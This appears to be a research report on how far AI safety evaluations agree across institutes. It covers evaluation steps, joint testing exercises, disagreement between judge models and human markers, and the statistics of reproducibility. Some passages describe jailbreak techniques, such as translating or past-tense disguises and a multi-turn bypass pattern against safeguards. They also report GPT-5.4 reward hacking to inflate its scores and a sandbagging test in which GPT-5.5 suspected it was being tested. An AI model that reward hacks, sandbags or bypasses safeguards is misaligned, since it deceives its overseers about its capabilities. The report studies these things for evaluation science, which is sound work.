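# Testing the evaluators: how far AI safety assessments agree, and what a conformance test for evaluators would need

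## What does it mean to test an AI evaluator?

An AI evaluator is an organisation or team that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities or unsafe behaviour and reports the results. Evaluators include AI companies, which test their own models, as well as government institutes and outside groups such as METR and Apollo Research. Company managers and officials use the results when they judge whether a model is safe enough to release. Testing an evaluator means checking whether its results are correct and whether another team would have got the same ones.

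In October and November 2024, government institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model anyone can download, on GSM8K, a public set of grade-school arithmetic problems. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported an accuracy of 96.4% from the American team, 94.8% from the British and, at first, 89.9% from the Singaporean. The American and Singaporean scores differed even though both teams had put the same eight worked examples in their prompts. After reviewing each other's code and transcripts, the three teams traced the gap to two details: how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text, and how much the model could write before the software cut it off. Singapore's updated figure was 96.2%.

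Arithmetic is close to the easiest case for testing an evaluator, because every problem has one undisputed right answer. A safety evaluation depends far more on the evaluator's judgment.

### The steps of an evaluation

An evaluator who wants to know whether a new model could help people break into company networks must first decide which attackers to worry about, because the rest of the test depends on that choice. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, the institute's staff describe working from risk models, which map the ways a capability could lead to real harm. If the worry is an inexperienced attacker, the test prompts should sound like one, and the staff suggest taking them from recorded conversations with such users. An evaluator worried about a state hacking team would write quite different prompts.

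Then the evaluator picks tasks. The UK staff found that a model's performance can vary greatly from one area of cyber work to another, so a weak score in one area is little evidence about the others, and the overall score depends partly on the mix of tasks. Public tasks are convenient, but they may have appeared in the model's training data, a problem evaluators call contamination. Private tasks avoid this, but outsiders can't inspect them. Technical faults can also prevent some tasks from being scored. *Why benchmarking is hard*, an account of running such tests by the research group Epoch AI, reports that OpenAI scored two of its models on only 477 of the 500 problems in a well-known coding benchmark because of infrastructure trouble.

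Two evaluators can also test a model with the same name and get different results because of the host, which runs the model on its computers and returns the answers. Some hosts compress the model to save memory, and some cut answers short. Epoch AI ran several openly available models through a range of hosting companies, keeping everything else constant, and every model's score depended on the host. In one case the setting that controls how much the model reasons never reached the host properly, and the model scored the same at all three reasoning levels. An evaluator can choose the host for an open model, but with a closed model the developer usually makes some of the choices that affect the result, including which version the evaluator sees, which protections are switched on, and how long the access lasts. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier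 AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, observe that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time.

A harness, which some papers call a "scaffold", consists of the prompts, tools, control loop, memory and limits that let a model attempt a task. A model needs hardly any harness to answer a quiz, but a lot to explore a network for hours. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on simulated networks when the harness used compaction, which preserves relevant information as a session grows long. An evaluator whose harness lacked that feature would have measured weaker performance from the same model. The right harness depends on the question. To compare two models, an evaluator can use the same harness for both and accept that one or both may fall short of their best. To find the most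 a model can do, it should use the strongest setup that a capable user would plausibly build.

Elicitation means drawing out the level of performance that the evaluator wants to measure. The evaluator rewrites prompts, adjusts settings, adds tools, and sometimes trains the model further or removes its refusals. Stopping too early produces a score below what the model could achieve, which is called under-elicitation. The evaluator can also inflate the score by tuning the prompts on the same tasks that will produce it. *Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the new name of the network behind the 2024 exercise), suggests splitting the tasks to prevent this. Two to five tasks are used for first experiments, 70 to 80% for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30% for the final score. The evaluator doesn't look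 at the last group until tuning is over, and still has to judge how much tuning is enough.

A test's budget can affect the result as much as any other factor. The budget covers the number of attempts, the hours, and the tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). OpenAI cites a UK government test on a simulated network in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. A score from such a test describes the model's performance at that budget and leaves its maximum performance unknown.

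Next, a grader turns the model's output into a score. The grader may be a fixed rule, a classifier, a person or another language model, called a judge. In the break-in example, the evaluator could hide a string of text in the target computer and use a fixed rule to check whether the model found it. A fixed rule can't determine whether a page of advice would have helped a novice, so for that the evaluator needs experts or a judge with a written marking guide. If it uses a judge, it also has to decide how many of the judge's marks a human should check.

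Aggregation combines the separate marks into one number. Suppose the model solves a certain task once in ten tries on average. Its average score on that task is 10%. If the evaluator instead counts the task as solved when any of ten tries succeeds, and the tries are independent, the chance of a pass is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Both figures are correct, but the average describes a user who tries once, while the 65% describes an attacker who can easily keep trying.

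Finally, the evaluator writes the report and decides how much of this to disclose. OpenAI recommends stating the claim that the test supports, the system tested, the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks for distorted results. Firm conventions don't exist yet. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 announcement from the US standards agency NIST, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

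### Capability, safeguards and propensity

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. A safeguard test checks whether someone can get past the model's protections (trained refusals, filters, monitors). A propensity evaluation measures how likely the model is to behave in a certain way, such as deceiving its user when that would help it finish a task.

Evaluators often run capability evaluations and safeguard tests on the same model in the same week, and can easily carry habits from one to the other. But the two treat refusals differently. When a model refuses a task in a capability evaluation, it may well have been able to do it, so the evaluator should report how many refusals there were or test a version without safeguards. A safeguard test measures the refusals themselves, and its usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attempts to obtain harmful output that the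 grader marks as successful.

When an evaluator tests a model's capabilities or safeguards, a stronger attempt gives a better answer, because a weak one makes the model look less capable or its safeguards look stronger than they are. OpenAI reports that UK government testers attacked GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards with a custom harness that maintained a bypass pattern across many turns of conversation, and that they found one pattern that worked on all the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. If the testers had tried only simple prompts, their result would have supported a claim only about simple prompts.

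Pushing a model harder doesn't help in the same way when testing propensity, because the pressure becomes part of the reason for the behaviour. The evaluator needs conditions like those of ordinary use, but the model may detect the difference. When Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform if high scores threatened its deployment, the model still answered correctly. Yet in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with 0% in the comparison condition. It is unclear how to interpret a good result under those circumstances, and OpenAI's recommendations leave open how to evaluate propensity claims. A standard for evaluators that works for capability tests may not work for propensity tests.

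### Following the rules, agreeing, and being right

Repeatability is agreement between results when the same evaluator repeats the same test with the same setup. Reproducibility is agreement when different evaluators run the same test. Singapore's first arithmetic score may have been very repeatable, since software that loses the same answers every time yields the same low number every time. It just wasn't reproducible. (Some wobble remains whatever the evaluator does. Even with the sampling randomness turned to zero, a model's answers can vary because of how the host batches requests.)

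One way to test evaluators is to check whether they agree. People who write standards for laboratories have long asked for other qualities too, and people discussing AI mix up the terms for them.

Conformance means that the evaluator's procedure and tools did what a written specification requires. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standards bodies' vocabulary, defines checking for conformance as a "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". The checker needs the specification, the code and the logs, but doesn't need to know what the right result was.

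Proficiency means getting the right result on items whose answer the organiser of the test already knows. A chemistry laboratory might receive a water sample with a known amount of lead in it. An AI evaluator might receive a reference model, in which the organiser has planted a capability or behaviour, or a set of transcripts that experts have already marked. The result that the organiser treats as correct is called the assigned value. The final draft of ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2023), the standard for organisers of such tests, uses a looser definition that requires criteria fixed in advance and a comparison between laboratories. It also describes a consensus value, which the organiser derives from the participants' own results.

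Accreditation is a third party's formal statement that an evaluator is competent, impartial and consistent in a stated kind of work. Its value depends on the checks behind it. Buyers of evaluations feel the lack of it. Shea Brown, who runs the AI auditing firm BABL AI, told fathomai in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that clients cannot tell from outside whether a firm can do the work. The newsletter campaigns for institutions that would accredit evaluators.

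A test is valid for a purpose if it measures what it is meant to measure (construct validity) and if the result carries over to conditions outside the test (external validity). Validity is a property of the test and its interpretation, so even an excellent evaluator can run an invalid test without making any mistakes.

Two evaluators can follow the same specification and get the same result, yet both be wrong. In an invented example, a specification tells evaluators to send a model 200 harmful requests and to count every reply that opens with a refusal phrase as a refusal. The model refuses 130 requests outright and answers 10 directly. In the other 60 cases, it opens by saying it can't recommend this, then gives the instructions anyway. One evaluator follows the specification and reports an attack success rate of 10 in 200, or 5%. A second evaluator runs the same test on its own computers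 and also gets 5%. Both have counted the 60 mixed replies as refusals, although those replies contain the harmful instructions, so the actual success rate is 70 in 200, or 35%.

An auditor who compared the logs with the specification would pass both evaluators, and an accreditation body that looked only at procedures might accredit them. A proficiency test would expose the error if the organiser had read and marked the replies beforehand. If the organiser instead used the participants' consensus as the assigned value, that value would be 5%, and a third evaluator who reported 35% would fail.

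METR measures capability as a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it predicts a model will complete with a given reliability. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. According to OpenAI, human reviewers then found that the model had earned some of its successes by reward hacking (exploiting shortcuts in the tasks or the scoring), and the estimate fell to about 6 hours without those successes. METR caught the problem because it had people read the runs. An evaluator following a specification that required only automatic scoring could have reported 13 hours and still met every requirement.

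### When a few points decide a release

Differences of this sort matter more because people act on the exact number. Safety frameworks, the documents in which developers say what they will do as their models become more dangerous, depend on thresholds. In one post, the UK AI Security Institute described its work on capability thresholds as identifying capabilities that point to severe risk, that evaluators can test for, and that should trigger action. It wanted to decide in advance which results would count as above a threshold. In the same post, its staff judged the science too young for an independent evaluation to certify a system as safe.

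Under a hypothetical developer's framework, a model that solves at least half of 200 cyber tasks may not go on sale without extra safeguards. The developer's team runs the tasks and counts 94 solved, or 47%. A government institute runs the same tasks on the same model and counts 107, or 53.5%. The gap of 6.5 points is the same as the one between the first Singaporean score and the American one in 2024, and a length limit is again the cause. The developer's software cut off 13 correct solutions before the model had finished writing them. The model could go on sale as it is under the developer's result, but it would need extra safeguards first under the institute's. If the institute had never run the test, the developer's team would have had little reason to look for the 13 missing answers, because 47% looks like an ordinary score.

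## How far apart are results when different institutions run the same test?

Few institutions have published separate results for the same test on the same model, so there is little evidence on how far they disagree. Most of it comes from cooperating government institutes, which shared their methods and tested a handful of models, often on harmless public questions. When two of them built their own setups for the same tasks, their average scores sometimes differed by less than one point and once by 23 points. Evaluators who test a dangerous capability without talking to each other could well differ by more.

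### Errors and choices in the 2024 pilot

In the arithmetic test of the 2024 pilot, Singapore's first score was well below the American and British ones, even though the three technical teams had been meeting every week and recording their settings. Nobody could have identified the cause from the scores alone. Singapore's prompts might have elicited less of the model's ability, its host might have run a compressed version, or the other two teams' software might have scored answers too leniently. The two higher scores are only weak evidence that the lower one was wrong, because both teams could have made the same mistake.

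The code and transcripts settled the question because they show what the model wrote separately from how the software interpreted it. With a transcript, a reviewer can see a correct answer that the software failed to extract, or a calculation that stopped midway because the model reached the length limit. Neither fault is an error in the model's arithmetic. Correcting the code almost eliminated the gap between Singapore's score and the American one, but the British score remained 1.6 points below the American score, a difference that may be due to chance.

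The same three teams also ran SQuAD2.0, a reading test that also tests whether models make up answers, because the passage doesn't answer some of the questions. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes reported scores of 82.7 for the American team, 77.5 for the Singaporean team and 73.3 for the British team. The American prompt told the model to reason step by step and gave it prescriptive instructions, which the team had spent extra time improving. The other two prompts had basic instructions and no step-by-step reasoning, though Singapore's included four worked examples.

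These scores are F1 scores, which give partial credit. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of words in the model's answer that are in the right answer) and recall (the share of words in the right answer that the model gave). Suppose the right answer is "Duke William" and the model writes "Duke William of Normandy". Two of its four words match, so precision is 0.5. It gave both words of the right answer, so recall is 1, and F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or about 0.67. An instruction to answer in as few words as possible can therefore raise a model's score without improving its understanding of the passage.

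Reading each other's transcripts had closed the gap on arithmetic, but it couldn't on SQuAD2.0, because the teams had chosen to put different amounts of effort into the prompt. The British figure is a fair measure of how the model does with a plain prompt, while the American figure is closer to a measure of how well it can do. The teams ended up looking at a range of scores across prompting strategies, which describes the model better than any of the three numbers alone. They also discussed registering an experiment's design before running it. For safety tests, the 9.4-point gap on SQuAD2.0 is probably the more worrying result. A parsing error can be fixed once someone finds it, but two competent teams that put different amounts of effort into elicitation will keep getting different scores.

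### One run, many markers

For its second exercise, in February 2025, the Network tried to settle such choices in advance. In the cybersecurity part, the members agreed on prompts and software, and the UK then ran everything, including 40 hacking tasks in English and Korean and a French set of 13,000 prompts, ten times each. The other members read the transcripts in the same software. The Network writes in its summary of the exercise, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), that this saved time. But because only the UK ran the tests, this part of the exercise couldn't show whether two institutes would have got the same results.

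The larger part of the exercise tested safety in ten languages. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's protections). Singapore ran them on Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two models anyone can download, and a judge marked the answers. Staff at the national institutes then marked the answers again in the languages they knew. Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin prompts themselves, to see whether the computing environment affected the results. The Japanese team found, for example, that attacks meant to override one model's instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. Its chapter of the full report doesn't compare these figures with Singapore's, so it gives no measure of how well the two runs agreed.

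The exercise did measure how often people disagreed with the judge. The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), gives disagreement rates of 18.9% for Japanese, 15.0% for Telugu, 10.6% for Mandarin and under 10% for the other seven languages. The most common reason was an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful content anyway, which the judge often passed and people usually did not.

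An overall disagreement rate can obscure a large difference in how many answers are marked unacceptable. On 400 Japanese prompts, the judge marked 41 of one model's answers as unacceptable, while the human annotators marked 81. For the other model, the counts were 11 and 30. The annotators also failed every answer that the judge failed, so all the judge's errors about harmful content were on the lenient side. An institute relying on the judge would have reported roughly half or less of the unacceptable answers that an institute with Japanese-speaking annotators would have reported from the same transcripts. The disagreement might have been larger if the annotators had not been able to see which model wrote each answer and what the judge had decided.

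The annotators didn't always agree among themselves either. One prompt asked how a rogue agent might learn to disable copyright enforcement. The model gave similar answers in English and French, but only the English annotator thought the details were too thin to act on. Korean reviewers often disagreed about borderline answers, and one changed their own mark on a second look. The Canadian institute, which marked the Cantonese answers, had trouble with a prompt about infringing the copyright in *The Waste Land*, because the request wasn't for anything illegal in Canada, where the copyright had expired at the start of 2016. Still, Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote, rather than to the annotators.

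In the third exercise, which the Network published in July 2025, the models acted as agents, using tools to carry out tasks. One strand dealt with fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Singapore again ran the tests, this time with 156 tasks in each of nine languages, and the national institutes again did the marking. The organisers had learned from the second exercise and kept the judges' verdicts off the annotators' main sheet. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* reports that one of the two judges disagreed with the human annotators on about 23% of cases on average, and the other on about 28%. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the range by language as 15 to 36% for the first judge and 23 to 41% for the second.

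Those rates are well above those from the second exercise, but the tasks, models and languages had changed along with the blinding, so it's hard to say how much each change contributed. An agent's transcript is also harder to mark than a single answer. Some agents began to carry out a malicious request, then paused to ask a question. People failed them for having started, while some judges passed them because they hadn't finished.

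The organisers caused some of the trouble by prompting the judges to work out first whether the user's request was malicious or harmless, which the organisers already knew for every task. In one task the user told the agent to move money from stolen accounts, and the judges classed the request as harmless. The French institute wrote an alternative prompt without this step and tried it on a different model.

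Some institutes also seem to have counted results differently. Canada's Farsi chapter gives one agent's pass rate in English as 57.1%, while France's chapter gives 60% for what appears to be the same run. The main report's formula for disagreement leaves out cases that the human annotators marked "not applicable", and its highest figure for any language is 41%. The Mandarin chapter, however, reports that the second judge disagreed with people on 45% of the fraud tasks and 65% of the leakage tasks, which it attributes partly to the "not applicable" cases. Everyone worked from transcripts that Singapore had produced, so differences like these can arise after the test is over.

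### A common setup with common faults

In the cybersecurity strand of the third exercise, the UK and Australian institutes and the EU AI Office ran tests on two openly released models, which the report calls Model E and Model F. They used two sets of capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent has to find a hidden string of text. Cybench has 40 tasks at a professional level, and Intercode has 79 easier ones. The institutes first ran baselines with identical settings (ten attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens, the same tools) to make sure their setups matched.

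Seah and colleagues pool the results by model and benchmark and don't give a separate baseline for each institute, so readers can't tell how closely the three institutes agreed before they started changing the settings. With those baselines, the study could have been the best published evidence on reproducibility for a capability that safety institutes care about.

The institutes then varied one setting at a time, and most of the changes made little difference. Rewording the agent's prompt or removing one of its tools had no significant effect on the success rate, though agents used far more tokens when a tool was missing. Without the Python tool, they ran Python from the command line, and Model F used 120 times as many tokens on Intercode. Doubling the token limit to 5 million barely helped Model E on Cybench. The choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect. With the standard prompt,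 Model E solved 67.5% of Intercode and 10.5% of Cybench. These results don't show that settings are unimportant in general, because the models were weak on the harder benchmark, and a model that is stuck after 1 million tokens will gain little from another 4 million.

The exception was temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. In the statistical analysis, Model E got significantly worse as the temperature rose, and Model F didn't. The detailed Intercode results show the same pattern for Model E, which tried more than twice as many distinct actions at the highest temperature as at the lowest and scored about 39% lower on average. But the report's key findings and the UK AI Security Institute's summary both identify Model F as the model sensitive to temperature. The analysis is more reliable because it contains the data, and the two labels seem to have been swapped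 in the key findings. Model F also ran with two further limits on randomness that Model E didn't have, which may be why its performance held steady.

Faults in the test setup caused some of the failures. In one Intercode task, the prompt instructed the agent to look at encrypt.txt, but the file on the machine was encrypt.py. Four of ten attempts failed as a direct result. Another task required a file from the internet that the test machine couldn't reach, though it opened normally in a browser. A keyword search through the transcripts found signs of such faults in 13% of Model E's failed attempts on Intercode and 40% of Model F's. The scores are probably too low, but not all of those attempts should be counted as lost successes, because a keyword search is crude and a stronger agent could have worked around many of the faults.

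If three institutes give the agent the same wrong file name, they will all record the same undeserved failures. In the pilot, the arithmetic mistake was discovered because the teams had written their own software and got different scores. When teams share software, such mistakes are less likely to produce different scores, so someone has to read the failed attempts even when the scores match.

### Two setups for the same twelve tasks

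In 2026 the Singaporean and Korean institutes went back to building separately, and published both sets of scores. Baek, Noh and colleagues describe the work in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*. The institutes wrote six scenarios each and agreed on the marking criteria. In one scenario, an assistant has to schedule a meeting with another company and circulate a summary of the previous meeting. The meeting notes also contain a reminder to consider suing that company, which must go only to colleagues. A run is fully correct if the agent does everything the task requires, and fully safe if the agent meets every applicable data-handling criterion. The institutes scored the two separately, so a run can be fully safe without being fully correct.

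Each institute ran all twelve scenarios ten times on each of three models, with the same judge but different harnesses. Singapore used its own software, while Korea built on Inspect, the UK institute's open-source framework. In both, another language model played the user. Singapore's software passed messages between the agent and the user, while Korea's agent had to call a tool to ask the user anything.

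| Scenarios | Model | Fully correct, Singapore's runs | Fully correct, Korea's runs | Fully correct and safe, Singapore's runs | Fully correct and safe, Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singaporean | A | 38.3% | 41.7% | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singaporean | B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singaporean | C | 50.0% | 43.3% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Korean | A | 71.4% | 70.0% | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| Korean | B | 74.5% | 66.7% | 36.4% | 31.7% |
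| Korean | C | 65.4% | 50.0% | 19.2% | 18.3% |

On the strictest measure, the share of runs that were both fully correct and safe, the two institutes' results are within 5 points of each other in five of the six rows. They differ by 23 points in the other row, Model B on the Singaporean scenarios. When the models are ranked by fully correct runs on those scenarios, Model B is the best of the three in Singapore's results and the worst in Korea's, so a company choosing an agent for office work would have got opposite advice about it from the two institutes. They did agree that Model B was careful with data on those scenarios, as it was fully safe in all 60 of Singapore's runs and 59 of Korea's.

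Some of the disagreement on the Korean scenarios comes from how unfinished runs were counted. Singapore excluded 17 of its 180 runs on these scenarios from its percentages because they hit a limit before finishing. Korea had no such runs. Counting the 17 runs as failures lowers Singapore's share of fully correct runs for Model C from 65.4% to 56.7% and narrows the gap with Korea from 15.4 points to 6.7. The two institutes' shares of fully correct and safe runs then agree to within 2 points for all three models. Either method is defensible, since a run that hits the limit may have been about to succeed, but the institutes' percentages aren't comparable until both use the same one.

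Differences in which runs were counted can't explain the 23-point gap for Model B, because neither institute left out any runs on the Singaporean scenarios. Baek and colleagues don't isolate a cause. They treated the differences between the two setups as part of the design, so they didn't swap components one by one to see which mattered. One possible cause is that in Korea's runs of these scenarios, all three models more often failed to reach the step at which they could have leaked something, which suggests that they got stuck earlier. The simulated user may also have contributed. In about 5% of Singapore's runs, mostly with Model B, it dropped its role and began offering to help the agent, though the researchers saw no sign that this changed the scores.

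The judge may also explain some of the gap. When people checked a tenth of the runs, they agreed with the judge on 405 of 408 criteria in Singapore's sample and 390 of 408 in Korea's. For Model B on the Singaporean scenarios, they overruled the judge on none of 61 criteria in Singapore's runs and two of 61 in Korea's. Even two wrong marks could matter, because the 61 criteria come from only about six runs and one wrong mark can change a run's result.

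These rates of agreement, 99.3% and 95.6%, are much higher than those in the Network's third exercise, and part of the improvement is probably real. The judge had to answer narrow factual questions, such as whether an email contained an API key (a password for software), whereas the earlier judges had to decide whether a whole run was safe. But the new figures also measure agreement on individual criteria, and each run has many. Agreement on whole runs in Singapore's sample was 91.7%. The remaining disputes were mostly about interpretation. In one case, an agent read only the titles of some software issues and not the text, which contained the sensitive data. The judge marked the agent safe because it had leaked nothing. The human annotator thought the criterion didn't apply, because the agent had never seen the sensitive data and so hadn't shown that it could keep it secret.

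### Testing a competitor's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. The exercise gives some idea of what happens when an evaluator applies one company's test to another company's model, although the two companies weren't repeating the same test. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's public interface and compared them with four of its own models. Both companies switched off some of the safeguards outside the models for the tests.

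One of OpenAI's tests was a version of StrongREJECT, a public jailbreak benchmark. OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in about 20 ways, for instance by translating it or by asking how people did the thing in the past. An automatic grader scored how harmful the answers were. The two Claude models did slightly worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff then read a large selection of the failures and concluded that grader errors caused most of this difference, but that the weaker results of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were real.

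The grader made mistakes on every model but more on Claude, and the published examples suggest why. One prompt came from a landlord who wanted to keep old people, disabled people and families with babies out of his flats without saying so. Sonnet 4 refused, and the grader scored that as successful resistance. Opus 4 listed lawful criteria for choosing tenants, told the landlord to apply them equally, and explained what fair housing law requires. The grader scored that as a failure. It tended to make mistakes when a model declined by steering the user towards something harmless, so a model that often declines this way gets a worse score than it deserves. When the judges in the Network's exercises made mistakes, they were mostly too lenient, so a correction that suits one grader could make another worse.

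OpenAI acknowledged that other features of the tests made the comparison uneven. In one test, OpenAI replayed to Claude conversations in which people had searched for weaknesses in particular OpenAI models. A model may do well on such a test because nobody has looked for its own weak points. OpenAI had also developed nearly all its scenarios for deceptive behaviour against its own smaller reasoning models. In a test where the model tutored a student without giving away the answer, OpenAI's models could take an extra layer of developer instructions, which Claude didn't offer. With that layer, o3 scored above 0.98 out of 1. OpenAI left the layer out of the main comparison to test both companies' models under the same conditions, so its own models had a weaker setup than many customers would use. OpenAI advised against sweeping conclusions and suggested that more standard harnesses would make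 future rounds easier.

Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models agreed with OpenAI's own on some models. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), o3 was the most robust, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse, including requests for detailed drug-making instructions. But o4-mini was also more willing to help, although it had been among the strongest models in OpenAI's jailbreak test. Both findings may be correct, because a model can be good at recognizing disguised questions and still be too helpful to users in Anthropic's simulated scenarios. A customer who had read only OpenAI's jailbreak results would have thought o4-mini was about as safe as o3.

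## When is a difference between two evaluators more than chance?

After the teams in the 2024 pilot corrected their code, the British arithmetic score was still 1.6 points below the American one. A gap that small could come from differences between the two setups or from chance. To judge which, a reader needs to know how much two scores usually differ when the setups are equally good.

### Items, runs and evaluators

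Chance affects a score in two ways. A benchmark's questions are a sample of the questions its makers could have written, and another sample might have suited the model better. The model may also answer the same question differently on another run. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the first data noise and the second prediction noise.

Scores vary between questions and between repeated attempts at the same question, and the share from each depends on the test. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the agency's statistical guidance, gives the example of two reasoning tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about tables, the models were fairly consistent on any one question but varied a lot between questions. When they had to decide whether an argument was valid, more of the variation came from repeated attempts at the same question. Extra runs would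 therefore reduce the variation in the score more on the argument task than on the table task.

The evaluator adds a further source of variation through its prompts, harness, limits and grader. If the sources are independent, their variances (squared standard deviations) add up. For a test with n questions and r runs of each question:

variance of a score = σ²(items) / n + σ²(runs) / (n × r) + σ²(evaluator)

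Adding questions shrinks the first two terms, while adding runs shrinks only the second. The evaluator term stays the same however much testing one evaluator does.

Chemists and engineers have the same problem, and ISO 5725, the international standard on measurement precision, deals with it by comparing laboratories. According to *A model and method for analyzing the precision of binary measurement methods* (2020), the standard requires identical objects and the same method for both repeatability (within one laboratory) and reproducibility (between laboratories). For AI evaluators, identical objects would mean the same model version and the same questions, so the item term drops out of the comparison.

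Takeshita, Morita and Suzuki (2026), in *Bootstrap-based estimation and inference for measurement precision under ISO 5725*, write the standard's model as

Y = μ + L + E

where Y is one result, μ is the general mean, L is the laboratory's own constant offset and E is the random error of a single repetition. If σ_L² is the variance of L and σ_r² the variance of E, the repeatability standard deviation is σ_r and the reproducibility standard deviation is σ_R = √(σ_L² + σ_r²).

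Suppose that repeats of a whole test have a standard deviation of 1 point and that evaluators' offsets have a standard deviation of 2 points. Then σ_R is √5, or about 2.2 points. Two results with standard deviation σ should differ by less than 1.96 × √2 × σ, or about 2.8σ, 95% of the time. This limit is about 2.8 points for one evaluator repeating the test and 6.2 points for two different evaluators. If each of the two averaged ten runs, their limit would fall only to 5.6 points.

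Evaluators can also get σ_r wrong. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) had language-model judges mark the same answers three times. At first, the judges looked perfectly consistent because the gateway that carried the requests returned a stored copy of the earlier reply for 99.8% of the repeats.

Reproducibility can be poor even when everyone has the original code. *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (Belz, 2021) collects eight scores that five teams reported for one essay-grading program, ranging from 0.680 to 0.732. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean, was 3.8% after a correction for the small sample. One team ran the original code with the same random seed in two computing environments and got 0.680 and 0.722, so the environment alone could produce most of the range. Belz recommends first measuring repeatability, the spread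 of scores under identical conditions, because without that baseline nobody can tell how much of the spread comes from changing the conditions.

### The pilot's scores

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes gave the British arithmetic score as 94.8 ± 0.6 and the American one as 96.4 ± 0.5, without defining the ±. The standard error of a proportion p over n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). The benchmark, GSM8K, has 1,319 test problems, so the standard error is √(0.948 × 0.052 / 1,319), or 0.6 points, for the British score and 0.5 points for the American one. The ± figures are therefore standard errors, and a 95% interval would be about twice as wide.

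The standard error of the difference is √(0.6² + 0.5²), or about 0.8 points, so the gap of 1.6 points is about 2 standard errors. If two setups were equally good, chance would produce a gap that large about 5% of the time. But three teams took part, and if all three setups were equally good, the chance that at least one of the three pairs would be that far apart is about 11%. The gap is therefore weak evidence that the British and American setups really differed.

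On the SQuAD2.0 reading test, the two teams' scores were 73.3 ± 0.4 and 82.7 ± 0.3, a gap of 9.4 points, or about 19 standard errors. Singapore's first arithmetic score was nearly 7 standard errors below the American one. Both gaps are too large to attribute plausibly to chance, and the teams could have established this from the scores and standard errors before reading any transcripts.

The 23-point gap between Singapore and Korea in 2026 is less clear-cut. On the Singaporean scenarios, Model B was fully correct and safe in 35 of Singapore's 60 runs and 21 of Korea's 60. If all the runs are independent, the gap is 2.6 standard errors. It was the largest of six gaps, and chance alone would produce a largest gap of at least this size about 5% of the time. The difference is probably real, especially since repeats of one scenario tend to vary less than this calculation assumes. But each set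 of 60 runs consists of ten repeats of six scenarios, and six scenarios are too few to predict how the two setups would compare on other office tasks.

The NIST guidance, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), has a term for each of these two questions. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on all the similar questions that could have been in it. Someone checking whether two evaluators ran a test the same way mostly needs benchmark accuracy, while an official worried about what the model will do after release needs generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy has wider error bars because it includes the uncertainty from which questions the benchmark's makers happened to choose.

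### Comparing answers question by question

The British and American teams both used arithmetic problems from GSM8K, and a hard problem tends to lower both scores. The calculation for the pilot ignored this and treated the teams as if each had drawn its own problems. A paired comparison removes the shared variation by counting only the questions that the model got right in one team's run and wrong in the other's. If the model got b questions right only in the British run and c right only in the American run, the difference is (b − c) / √(b + c) standard errors.

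A gap of 1.6 points on GSM8K is about 21 problems. If the model solved 21 problems only in the American run and none only in the British run, the difference is 21/√21, or 4.6 standard errors, and almost certainly real. If it solved 41 only in the American run and 20 only in the British run, the difference is 2.7 standard errors. If the errors in the two runs were unrelated, the split would be about 66 to 45, and the difference would be 2.0 standard errors. All three cases fit the published totals, so a reader needs the results for each problem to tell which is correct.

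*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) shows that accounting for shared questions can change whether a difference is statistically significant. Six models answered largely the same safety questions with and without various harnesses. ReAct, a harness that lets the model reason and call simple tools in a loop, lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 points. When Gringras treated the two sets of answers as independent, the 95% interval ran from −1.7 to +0.2, which includes zero. Accounting for the shared questions narrowed the interval to −1.2 to −0.2, which made the result significant without any new data.

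### What an error bar leaves out

An error bar that covers only item sampling does not reflect the evaluator's own choices. Singapore's first arithmetic score would have had a standard error of 0.8 points by the formula above, but it was 6.3 points below the score the same team got with corrected software. The formula does not account for the fault because every question went through the same software.

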